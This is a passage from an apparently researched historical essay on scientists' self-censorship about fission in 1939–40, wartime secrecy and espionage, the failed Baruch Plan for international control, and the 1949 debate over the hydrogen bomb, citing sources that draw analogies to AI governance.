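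Joliot gave his reasons in a letter of 19 April. He wrote that he understood Szilard's concerns and accepted the principle of an agreement, but that it could work only if it included every laboratory capable of studying the question. Journals and newspapers were already explaining how fission could release energy. He called these his only reasons, but Weart found that the team later remembered others. Joliot disliked secrecy and believed in the international fellowship of scientists. The team feared losing credit to rivals, and with it the money to develop nuclear power. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia physics. Weart thinks they might have found the pact more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written.

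Joliot's team in France also considered the danger distant. People then imagined an atomic bomb as tons of natural uranium, and the team was right that nobody would build one like that soon. The team expected reactors to come much earlier. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, found the same attitude among nuclear physicists in general. It was common knowledge in 1939 that a bomb had become more likely, but physicists assumed that the next generation would build it, and few thought deeply about the moral consequences.

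Pegram decided to let the Columbia papers appear, partly because of a misunderstanding. According to Szilard, Rabi had visited Illinois and found that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist there, already knew about the results. Rabi concluded that the secret was out, but Szilard had told Goldhaber in confidence.

On 22 April *Nature* published the French team's estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government and began experimenting with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Weart concludes that the French paper set off official research programmes in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

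Silence might have delayed these programmes, though probably not by years. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer all independently thought of the chain reaction within about a week of the news of fission. German scientists had discovered fission and could have counted the neutrons themselves. But the measurement was difficult, and in early 1939 only the groups in Paris and New York were attempting it. If both had kept quiet, officials in Berlin and London would have had less reason to spend money on uranium that spring.

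### Why the attempt of 1940 succeeded

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, while those in the United States and the Soviet Union kept publishing. Szilard asked the US government's new uranium committee, under Lyman Briggs, to organise secrecy. He suggested extra pay for young physicists to compensate them for giving up publications they needed for their careers. The committee was almost inactive, and at a meeting in April 1940 an admiral proposed that the scientists censor themselves.

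Szilard had already started holding back research. In February he had sent the *Physical Review* a paper calculating that a reactor made of uranium and carbon would probably work, and asked the editor not to print it yet. The request was partly a precaution and partly a threat, since Szilard recalled planning to publish unless the government acted on uranium. Albert Einstein mentioned the forthcoming paper in a letter that an adviser forwarded to President Roosevelt. Szilard also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to withhold a doctoral thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons that was already in proof.

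That spring Anderson and Fermi measured how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons. The absorption was low, so carbon might be suitable for a reactor. When Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret, Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd. But Pegram, who had allowed publication a year earlier, now asked Fermi to withhold the result, and he did.

In late May Louis Turner sent Szilard his paper predicting the element later named plutonium. Turner had not grasped the element's full military significance, but Szilard saw that extracting it would be far easier than enriching uranium. Szilard wrote back that his own paper was secret, implying that an official effort to withhold papers was under way, and Turner asked the journal to delay publication.

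These private arrangements did not stop every sensitive paper. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had bombarded uranium with neutrons and produced a new element, later named neptunium. Producing it was the first step in the process Turner had predicted, because neptunium decays into plutonium. McMillan and Abelson had not connected their work with the fission problem. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

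Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had by then proposed a better method, censorship, at a meeting of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. The physicist Henry Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official 1945 account, dates the proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June. Breit became chairman of a subcommittee on uranium and wrote to ask journal editors to send him papers on fission before publication. He usually mailed each paper to the other members, who included Wigner and Pegram, and then told the editor whether to print it. He expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a tribute to the authors' public spirit.

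Within a few weeks the subcommittee controlled all American publication on fission, although it had no legal power. Smyth wrote that the arrangement was still nominally in effect in June 1945. By then the subcommittee had almost nothing to review, because most physicists had gone into war work.

The military situation did much to persuade physicists. German troops were defeating France as Breit wrote his letters. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told him that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier but now felt the country was "essentially on a war basis". Breit's task was also easier than Weisskopf's, because he needed the agreement of American editors, whereas Weisskopf had needed competing laboratories in four countries to trust one another. Since the British, French and Germans had already stopped publishing, American physicists had less reason to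 fear that foreign rivals would take the credit.

Breit's system restricted publication to protect research. The physicists who most feared the bomb were among those who did most to start work on it. Szilard had drafted the August 1939 letter in which Einstein alerted Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb, and he pressed officials for money throughout the following year. In Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in early 1940 that a bomb might need only a pound or two of uranium-235, and they sent their findings to the government in a secret memorandum. Frisch later said he had continued because Britain was at war and some German scientists had very probably had the same idea, which is a version of the replaceability argument.

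### Did silence about carbon mislead Germany?

Weart suggests that publishing the carbon figure might have changed the course of the war. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down while absorbing very few of them, because slow neutrons are more likely to split uranium-235. The moderator can be graphite, which is a form of carbon, or heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen. In 1940 the world's main source of heavy water was a single plant in Norway.

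In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg tested graphite and found that it absorbed too many neutrons. The German programme turned to heavy water. Germany had captured the Norwegian plant that produced it, but the Allies repeatedly sabotaged the plant, and the programme never had enough heavy water for a working reactor. If Bothe had simply made a mistake, Fermi's unpublished figure could have revealed it. After the war Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading theorist, encouraged the view that Bothe had made one, blaming him for leaving air between the graphite blocks.

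Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject most of this story. They recalculated the wartime results using modern data. Scientists on both sides had underestimated how much carbon scatters neutrons, which made their graphite seem about 20 per cent more absorbent than it was. By the corrected figures, the German graphite was still considerably worse than any that Fermi's group considered.

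| Material | Absorption, wartime figure (millibarns) | Absorption, corrected (millibarns) | Impurities, corrected (parts per million of boron) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German graphite (Siemens) | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| American graphite (AGX grade) | 6.7 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| American graphite (Speer) | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| American graphite (AGOT grade) | 5.0 | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | – | 3.2 | 0 |

A millibarn is a unit for how likely a nucleus is to capture a passing neutron. The last column gives the amount of boron that would absorb as many neutrons as all the impurities combined. Boron is the worst contaminant, since it captures slow neutrons more than 200,000 times as readily as carbon.

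Bothe tried to allow for impurities by burning a sample of the graphite, measuring how many neutrons the ash absorbed, and subtracting the result. But some of the boron escaped during burning, by a process that scientists understood only in the 1950s, so he wrongly attributed the neutrons it had absorbed to carbon. A colleague's earlier test of graphite had found no boron. Park and colleagues calculate that air gaps would have caused a much larger error than Bothe's. Several months later Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen did detect boron in the Siemens graphite, but Bothe apparently never heard about it directly.

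Bothe was therefore wrong about carbon but right that the graphite available to him was impractical. Siemens had made it from imported American petroleum coke until January 1940, and during the war had to use worse materials derived from coal. The Americans came close to giving up graphite too. According to *Revisiting the failure of Germany's wartime nuclear program*, EPJ H's summary of the study it published, equally pessimistic tests in January 1941 discouraged both Bothe and Fermi. Later that year, the Americans found an exceptionally pure coke from Pennsylvania that their manufacturers could use.

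Fermi's figure might still have led Bothe to suspect that his sample was impure. A Siemens manager told Heisenberg in 1947 that the firm could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940, but a reactor needs tons of it. Ord gives another reason to doubt how much secrecy mattered, which is that Soviet physicists published an accurate measurement of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940 and the Germans do not seem to have noticed. Withholding Fermi's figure deprived Germany of a clue, but the shortage of pure graphite was probably the greater obstacle.

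### Two verdicts on secrecy

Grace's study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, examined Szilard's campaign. *New report* (2015), MIRI's summary of her findings, says the campaign probably slowed the German project "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. It may not have made much actual difference, because the Germans ended up far behind for unrelated reasons.

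Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, compares this with Ord's verdict and finds Ord more sceptical, mainly because Soviet spies obtained so much. Ord credits Szilard with some successes, above all in stopping Turner's paper. But he also lists important results that physicists published openly, including the French work on chain reactions, the Soviet work on moderators and the Berkeley letter on neptunium. Countries that could have benefited from the last two missed them at the time through inattention, not because of censorship.

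The two verdicts are compatible because Grace was mainly judging a campaign aimed at Germany, while Ord was also judging the secrecy of a huge project that Soviet agents had penetrated. Secrecy seems to have worked against Germany. In 1945 the British detained ten German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house, and secretly recorded their conversations. Wellerstein examines the recordings in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013). When the detainees tried to remember signs of Allied interest in uranium, they recalled hints from 1940, such as a letter from an acquaintance who was separating isotopes with General Electric. Wellerstein infers that they had no truly specific intelligence.

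This ignorance may not have held them back. By Ord's account, German scientists worked out the potential of plutonium for themselves in July 1940, about two months after Turner. They lacked the means to make it. The American programme employed about 125,000 people at its peak and spent roughly two-thirds of its money on building plants. The German programme never received comparable support or achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

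Wellerstein told Grace that the self-censorship campaign was Szilard's most important contribution, because it led to lasting institutions of secrecy. Physicists first withheld their own papers, and then journals screened papers for the whole profession. Civilian officials took over next, and by 1943 the Army was in charge. The people who designed these controls, including the military planners, expected most of them to end soon after the war.

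### What secrecy could not do

Censorship left a visible gap in the journals. Ord writes that Soviet scientists realised in 1940 that the United States must be working on a bomb, because prominent physicists and chemists had stopped publishing. In the best-known case, Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals in early 1942 for responses to his own work on fission. He found none, and saw that the leading American researchers were no longer publishing. He wrote to Stalin that April, urging him to start work on a uranium bomb.

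Spies gave the Soviet Union far more. In September 1941 John Cairncross, a British civil servant with access to secret files, passed it a summary of the MAUD report, in which a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible. Soviet officials learned of the report's findings at about the same time as American scientists, who had to wait because Briggs had filed away the copy sent to him. In 1943 Soviet physicists learned through espionage that reactors could make plutonium, and only then looked up the neptunium letter that McMillan and Abelson had published three years earlier. The silence about Turner's idea had kept it from the Soviet Union for almost three years, much longer than from Germany.

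The most damaging information came from inside Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bombs. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist who had come with the British team, supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, an American physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, passed on information independently of him. Atomic espionage yielded 10,000 typewritten pages in total, according to one Soviet estimate. Historians often estimate that it saved the Soviet programme one or two years.

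Soviet recruiters found that appeals to the good of the world worked better than money. The Soviet Union was also an American ally and was openly receiving American supplies and industrial information. Breit's system had depended on physicists agreeing about whom to withhold research from, and some who agreed about Nazi Germany disagreed about the Soviet Union.

The bombing of Hiroshima also revealed that an atomic bomb was possible. Until then, governments had risked spending enormous sums on something that might not work. On 12 August 1945 the US government released Smyth's account to show scientists what they could discuss and what they still had to keep secret. The first version included a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which fission products absorb neutrons and can stop the chain reaction. Officials deleted that sentence from the second version, but Soviet readers compared the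 two line by line and inferred from the deletion that the problem was important.

In 1964 the US government's Livermore weapons laboratory in California began testing how much protection the remaining secrets gave. The test was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to acquire nuclear weapons. The laboratory hired physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and knew nothing secret about weapons, and asked them to design a nuclear explosive using only published information. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work, and Robert Selden later replaced Pipkorn. When they wanted to test a component, they described the experiment in writing, and weapons experts calculated the result. They chose the more difficult of the two wartime designs, a plutonium bomb set off by implosion, in which explosives squeeze the metal from all sides. They finished the design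 in less than three years. The laboratory's experts judged that the device would have worked, with an explosive power comparable to that of the Hiroshima bomb.

### Once Germany was out of the race

In late 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, set up a mission to follow the Allied armies and find out what the Germans had achieved. He chose Colonel Boris Pash to lead it, with the physicist Samuel Goudsmit as chief scientist. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Goudsmit knew many of the German scientists but had no first-hand knowledge of the American project, so he could question prisoners without revealing anything about it. In November 1944 his team found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were still at an early stage. The historian Houghton writes that American intelligence established in 1944 that Germany would not have a bomb in time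 to affect the war.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, left at the end of 1944. He had started working on the bomb in Liverpool because he believed that only the threat of retaliation could stop Hitler from using one. Once it was evident that the Germans had abandoned their project, he saw no reason to stay. He also later recalled his shock at hearing Groves say, at a private dinner in March 1944, that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally.

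Rotblat's departure had no visible effect on the project or on his colleagues. Security officers accused him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviet Union, which he disproved. James Chadwick, the head of the British team, asked him not to discuss his reasons with anyone at Los Alamos, and Rotblat told colleagues he was leaving because he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. Because they did not know he had resigned on principle, his resignation could not encourage them to do the same.

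In a 1985 essay, Rotblat tried to explain why the other scientists had stayed. The reason he heard most often was scientific curiosity. Those who gave it wanted to see whether their predictions were right and intended to debate the bomb's use afterwards. Some hoped to save American lives by ending the war with Japan and planned to oppose the bomb once peace came. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that these groups together were a minority, and that most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

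Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test. Robert Wilson, who headed a research division at Los Alamos, said years later that he would like to think he could have walked away at that point, but that no one was discussing the idea. By then the bomb had a new intended use and was nearly finished.

Scientists who objected tried mainly to influence how the government would use the bomb. They were most active at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had done much of its work on reactors and plutonium before other laboratories finished theirs. In June 1945 a committee there under James Franck, a German émigré and Nobel laureate, urged the government in the Franck Report to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of the United Nations, instead of dropping it on Japan without warning. The committee argued that a surprise attack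 would lose the United States public support around the world, start an arms race and make it harder to achieve international control, which Bohr was already urging on Allied leaders.

Four senior physicists advising the government, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Lawrence and Arthur Compton, rejected a demonstration of the bomb. They wrote, "We see no acceptable alternative to direct military use." Three of them had taken part in the debates over secrecy or the chain reaction in 1939 and 1940.

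Szilard, who had helped write the Franck Report, then organised a petition to President Truman. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes how he first opposed any use of the bomb but moderated the petition over several drafts. The final version, dated 17 July 1945, the day after the first test, carried his signature and 69 others. It asked Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had published detailed peace terms and Japan had refused to surrender, and to consider the danger of an arms race.

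At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project enriched uranium, many people signed the petition before military authorities stopped its circulation. They called it a security risk because it implied that a usable bomb existed. Oppenheimer persuaded Teller not to circulate it at Los Alamos, arguing that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Groves insisted that it go through official channels and did not forward it to the office of Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, until August. Stimson's assistant filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor Truman saw it.

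Secrecy had limited the number of possible signers from the start. Groves let workers know only what they needed for their own jobs, so many did not know they were helping to build a bomb.

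## Why did the plan for international control of atomic energy fail?

Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, while the Manhattan Project was still building the bomb. He urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks on international control, meaning joint regulation of atomic weapons and of the science, materials and plants behind them. He warned that an arms race would follow otherwise. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a history of the early proposals, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out that Bohr did not explain how control would work or what would happen to existing bombs. Bohr thought he had made an impression on Roosevelt, but Roosevelt mainly concluded that Bohr might be a security risk.

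By the end of 1945, international control was American policy. In November, President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that no country could keep a monopoly on atomic weapons and that there was no adequate military defence against them. The Soviet Union agreed in December to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946.

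Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why such a radical idea gained support so quickly. Many people expected atomic bombs to wipe out cities in any future major war. The Second World War had discredited ordinary politics, governments were already founding new international bodies, and the atomic scientists, suddenly famous, campaigned for control. Some officials also changed their minds. In December 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, wanted the Soviet Union to make concessions, such as liberalising its domestic rule, in return for atomic information. By September 1945 he was proposing a covenant under which the Soviet Union would not develop the bomb, and the West would share peaceful uses of atomic energy and agree not to use the bomb. But by the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had largely given up hope of an agreement.

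### The Acheson–Lilienthal Report

The State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, to prepare an American proposal. The committee appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency. Robert Oppenheimer supplied the physics, and the other three were company executives. After seven weeks, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) presented their plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. It was the fullest attempt of the period to decide who could do which kinds of nuclear work according to how much each kind would help someone build a bomb.

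The consultants first looked for a way to make inspection work, with nations promising not to build bombs and inspectors checking that they kept the promise. They concluded unanimously that this would fail if nations kept their own enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors. Such plants serve both peaceful and military purposes, so inspectors would have to find out how the operators intended to use the product. A single enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments and keep track of scientists and probably students. The consultants doubted that talented people would take a job that consisted of auditing and looking for bad faith. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, and could not recognise a plant that worked on a principle they had never heard of. A country that suspected its neighbour of cheating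 would also have a strong reason to cheat.

Their solution was to transfer the dangerous activities from individual nations to an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. Inspectors would no longer need to judge intentions. For example, because only the Authority could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its owner planned to do with the ore.

The consultants called an activity dangerous if it helped to obtain raw materials, produce fissile material in quantity, or make that material into weapons.

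| "Dangerous": reserved for the Authority | "Safe": open to nations, mostly under licence |
|---|---|
| Prospecting for, mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium | Using radioactive tracers in science and medicine |
| Enriching uranium | Running small research reactors |
| Making plutonium in reactors and separating it | Running power reactors on treated fuel supplied by the Authority |
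| Research on atomic explosives | All other research |

The Authority would study atomic weapons itself. Barnard and colleagues argued that a ban on this research would be hard to enforce and dangerous, because nobody knew what further weapons were possible. To recognise a new threat, the Authority had to know at least as much as anyone trying to evade its controls. National laboratories would have to limit their research, but weapons research would continue under international management.

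The line between safe and dangerous depended on "denaturing" uranium-235 and plutonium. The consultants thought the Authority could add a substance that made them unsuitable for bombs but still usable as reactor fuel. They admitted that a country could remove the substance with a large effort, and estimated that it might take two or three years to turn the fuel from one power reactor into a few weapons. Other scientists and General Groves soon criticised the idea as impractical, and Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that later experience has not supported it. Even if denaturing had worked, only the dangerous reactors and plants could make the fuel, so the Authority would have had to generate about as much power in its own reactors as nations generated in the safe ones.

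The plan also included a safeguard in case it collapsed. The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among countries so that no country could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory. The consultants thought a country that did so would need about a year to build enough bombs to pose a serious threat, which would give the others time to respond.

It was harder to decide how to get from an American monopoly to this balance. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, describes how Acheson's committee, which included Groves, insisted on a section about the stages of the transition. The consultants thought that writing distrust of other nations into the plan was bad tactics, but they feared that somebody else would write the section if they refused. They put control of raw materials first and set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. They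 also assured American readers that if the plan broke down during the transition, the country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". The State Department published the report, so Soviet officials could read this assurance too.

### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and insisted on revising their plan. He presented his version to the UN commission on 14 June 1946.

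Baruch kept the Authority but reduced its role in mining, after mining executives told him that international ownership would be unmanageable. His main addition was a demand for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its decisions, and Baruch wanted to suspend that veto whenever the Council dealt with atomic violations. The United States had itself supported the veto during the UN Charter negotiations, because it would not let other countries order its forces into action.

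Acheson, Lilienthal and their groups opposed the penalties as unworkable. Critics, including the commentator Walter Lippmann, saw that abolishing the veto would achieve little. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious penalty would be war, and the other countries could go to war without the Council's permission. But Baruch had told the American public that abolishing the veto was vital, which made it hard for him to compromise.

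Baruch's order of steps caused as much trouble. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, he insisted on a survey of Soviet resources before the United States disclosed anything comparable. They call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could learn where Soviet uranium was and then abandon the process with little to lose. Baruch changed less than this suggests, because the consultants had already made control of raw materials the Authority's first task, and Wu finds that he added little detail on stages. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium reserves. The United States was asking for information on both before deciding whether to continue the process.

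### The Soviet proposal and the end of the talks

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, proposed the opposite order five days later. Governments would first sign a treaty banning atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of it taking effect. Only then would they set up a system of control. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Only the United States had atomic bombs then, and it would have had to destroy them before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

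The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on when the Americans would give up their bombs or how international control would work. In October 1946 the scientific committee of the UN Atomic Energy Commission reported that it had found no technical reason to think effective control impossible. American negotiators said they would dispose of their bombs once safeguards were working, but would not say when that would be. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, rejected international ownership of nuclear plants as "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable". Soviet negotiators later accepted periodic inspection of declared sites, but they opposed permanently stationed inspectors and made almost no proposals for finding secret plants.

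On 30 December 1946 the commission endorsed the substance of the American plan by ten votes to none. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, so in practice the plan could not go ahead. By then, in Zaidi and Dafoe's account, the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. The commission admitted deadlock in May 1948. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped that November. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952, according to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

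### Why it failed

Soviet determination to build a bomb is probably the most important reason the plan failed. Historians believe that Stalin was fully committed to building one after August 1945 and was unlikely to accept any form of international control. He also opposed admitting foreign inspectors. Forty years later, Gromyko said he had no doubt that Stalin would have built a bomb whatever happened in the talks. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that historians have studied Soviet decisions much less than American ones.

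The American terms gave Stalin good reasons to refuse, whatever he had already decided. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the United States should go on making bombs during most of the transition to international control. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, expected any controlling organisation to be American in practice, because the United States and its allies dominated the United Nations. Inspectors could also have revealed the location of Soviet plants to a country able to bomb them. Fear of such an attack had some basis, since several American generals favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum requiring Moscow to accept the Baruch Plan or face atomic attacks on its nuclear facilities.

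Secrecy made American officials less willing to bargain, because it hid from them how short their lead was and how few bombs they had. In September 1944 two senior science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Groves, who controlled most of the secret information, usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty. His estimate relied partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, so few people could challenge it, and Truman believed him. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) notes that some policymakers expected the monopoly to last indefinitely. Even military planners did not know how many bombs existed. A plan from January 1946 assumed 196, when the country had about seven.

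Domestic politics also weakened the effort. News of a Soviet spy ring in February 1946 turned many Americans against sharing any atomic information. At the same time, Congress was deciding whether soldiers or civilians should run the American nuclear programme, and scientists who might have examined the international plan focused on that dispute instead. Truman's choice of Baruch to lead the negotiations pleased Congress, but Baruch knew little about atomic energy and preferred no agreement to further concessions.

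Secrecy and domestic politics help explain the terms the United States offered. They explain the plan's failure only if the Soviet Union would have accepted better terms, and the evidence for that is weak. Gromyko objected to international ownership and intrusive inspection, both of which the consultants had proposed in their original report. Presenting that report unchanged would have removed the quarrel over the veto, but the Authority would still have owned Soviet uranium mines and sent its staff across Soviet territory.

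Zaidi and Dafoe therefore call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. They argue that better drafting could not have solved the problem of monitoring. Monitoring thorough enough to convince Washington that Moscow had no secret programme would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack, so Moscow would not have accepted it. The order of steps posed a similar problem. If the United States disarmed first, the Soviet Union could keep working in secret and end up with the only bombs. If the Soviet Union opened its territory first, the United States could learn where its targets were and then withdraw from the agreement with its arsenal intact.

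They think only very different circumstances could have produced an agreement, such as Stalin dying in 1945 and leaving more accommodating successors, or the two countries having equal nuclear and conventional forces. Nobody can test such conjectures, and a single failure cannot prove that every version of the plan was hopeless. The idea about equal forces can at least be compared with a later case, the NPT of 1968. Benjamin Boudreaux of RAND, an American research organisation, and his colleagues contrast that treaty with the Baruch Plan in an argument that Hatz summarises. They argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that a proposal which locks in one country's lead is unlikely to look fair to its rivals. By the time of the NPT, each superpower could devastate the other, and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading further. The treaty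 also required much less of them, because it let both keep their weapons and continue weapons research.

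## Why did the 1949 appeal not to develop the hydrogen bomb fail?

In September 1949 an American aircraft over the North Pacific picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic bomb. Some American scientists and officials wanted to respond by building the Super, the hydrogen bomb that physicists had been discussing since 1942. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the American nuclear programme, asked its scientific advisers, who met in Washington on 29 and 30 October. They advised against building it, largely because it would be so destructive. Three months later President Truman decided to go ahead.

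The advisers did not oppose nuclear weapons in general. Robert Oppenheimer chaired the group, and Enrico Fermi, Isidor Rabi and James Conant were members. David Lilienthal, who had led the consultants on international control in 1946, now chaired the Commission. In *Development of a “Super” Bomb*, Lilienthal (1949) told Truman on the Commission's behalf that the reaction had no apparent peacetime use. The dispute was therefore about whether restraint would make the United States safer.

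### What the advisers recommended

The advisers on the General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a determined effort had a "better than even chance" of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. Nobody yet had a workable design. Calculations could help, but only a full test would do much to show whether a design worked, and it might take many tests to find a working design or establish that none was possible. The government therefore could not learn whether a hydrogen bomb was possible before deciding whether to build one.

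Once designers could ignite the fuel, they could make the explosion larger by adding deuterium, a cheap heavy form of hydrogen. The committee expected a bomb hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones, able to devastate hundreds of square miles. Only the size of the aircraft carrying it would limit its power, and delivery by ship would remove that limit. Smaller versions seemed to offer no economic advantage over ordinary atomic bombs, so the reason to build a Super was to destroy very large areas, which in practice meant cities.

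All eight members of the General Advisory Committee who were present opposed an all-out effort to develop the hydrogen bomb. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted an unconditional commitment never to produce it. They wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide", and that its dangers to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage. They argued that if the Soviet Union built and used a hydrogen bomb, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. They also thought that by refusing to build the weapon, the United States could provide "by example some limitations on the totality of war".

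Fermi and Rabi condemned the weapon even more strongly, as "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted to link American restraint to Soviet restraint. They proposed that the President invite all nations to pledge not to develop it. The pledge would need no inspectors, because a country that broke it would eventually have to test its bomb, and other countries could probably detect the test. The proposal avoided the problem that had defeated the Baruch Plan, since neither side would have to open its mines and factories to the other. A country could still secretly do everything short of a test, but it would then face American atomic bombs.

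*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) finds both statements incomplete. The condition in Fermi and Rabi's minority statement implied that the United States would need a Super if the Soviet Union built one, yet they also thought atomic bombs were enough for retaliation. Neither group explained what a Soviet Super would change, although this danger most worried those who wanted to build the bomb.

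### The line between boosters and the Super

The committee wanted more of almost every other kind of nuclear weapon. It recommended urgent studies of new plants to produce fissile material and more work on atomic bombs for battlefield use. It also strongly favoured boosted fission weapons, provided a test planned for 1951 went well. A boosted weapon is an atomic bomb that contains a little deuterium and tritium, both heavy forms of hydrogen. The fission explosion makes these fuse, and the fusion releases neutrons that split more of the uranium or plutonium.

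In a booster, fusion makes a fission bomb more efficient, whereas in a Super, fusion could in principle make the explosion as large as the designers liked. The weapons were easy enough to tell apart, but research on them would have been much harder to separate. Oppenheimer himself had recommended boosters in 1944 as an experimental step towards the Super, and in 1948 Conant had been uneasy about them for that reason.

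The same reactors could also serve both boosters and the Super. The General Advisory Committee asked for reactors that would produce spare neutrons for several purposes, including making tritium, which boosters needed and the Super almost certainly did too. The majority responded that the Commission and its contractors should understand that the reactors were not intended as a step towards the Super. This distinction depended on intention, which the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants had decided inspectors could not reliably check.

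Later events suggest that research on fission bombs would not have stayed separate from research on the hydrogen bomb. The idea that eventually made a hydrogen bomb possible was to use one bomb to compress the fuel of another. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, report that the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam first thought of it while trying to make fission bombs more efficient, work the committee supported.

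A ban on testing would have been easier to monitor, though it too would have needed careful drafting. A boosted fission bomb also produces some fusion, and a bomb that uses only fission can be very powerful. In November 1952 the United States exploded an all-fission bomb called King that was about forty times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. A pledge about "weapons of this category", in Fermi and Rabi's phrase, would have needed a limit on the amount of fusion or the size of the explosion.

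### The case for building it

The physicists Edward Teller, Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez led the scientific campaign for the Super. Their main ally on the Commission was Lewis Strauss, who on 5 October had called for an effort comparable, if necessary, to the one that produced the first atomic bomb. Lawrence and Alvarez warned Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. They had little evidence, but they pointed out that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitza was an authority on light elements, and reasoned that a country behind in atomic bombs had every incentive to get the Super first. Teller wrote that if the Soviet Union demonstrated the Super before the United States had it, "our situation will be hopeless".

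McMahon attacked the moral distinction between atomic and hydrogen bombs. He told Truman that conventional air raids on Hamburg and Tokyo had each killed more people than the Hiroshima bomb, and asked why scorching 1,000 square miles with one Super was worse than doing it with 143 atomic bombs. One adviser, Oliver Buckley, had raised the same doubt at the October meeting, and Conant had answered that there were grades of morality. Lee DuBridge, another adviser and the president of the California Institute of Technology, replied to the argument by asking why the country should make its moral position worse if it was already bad.

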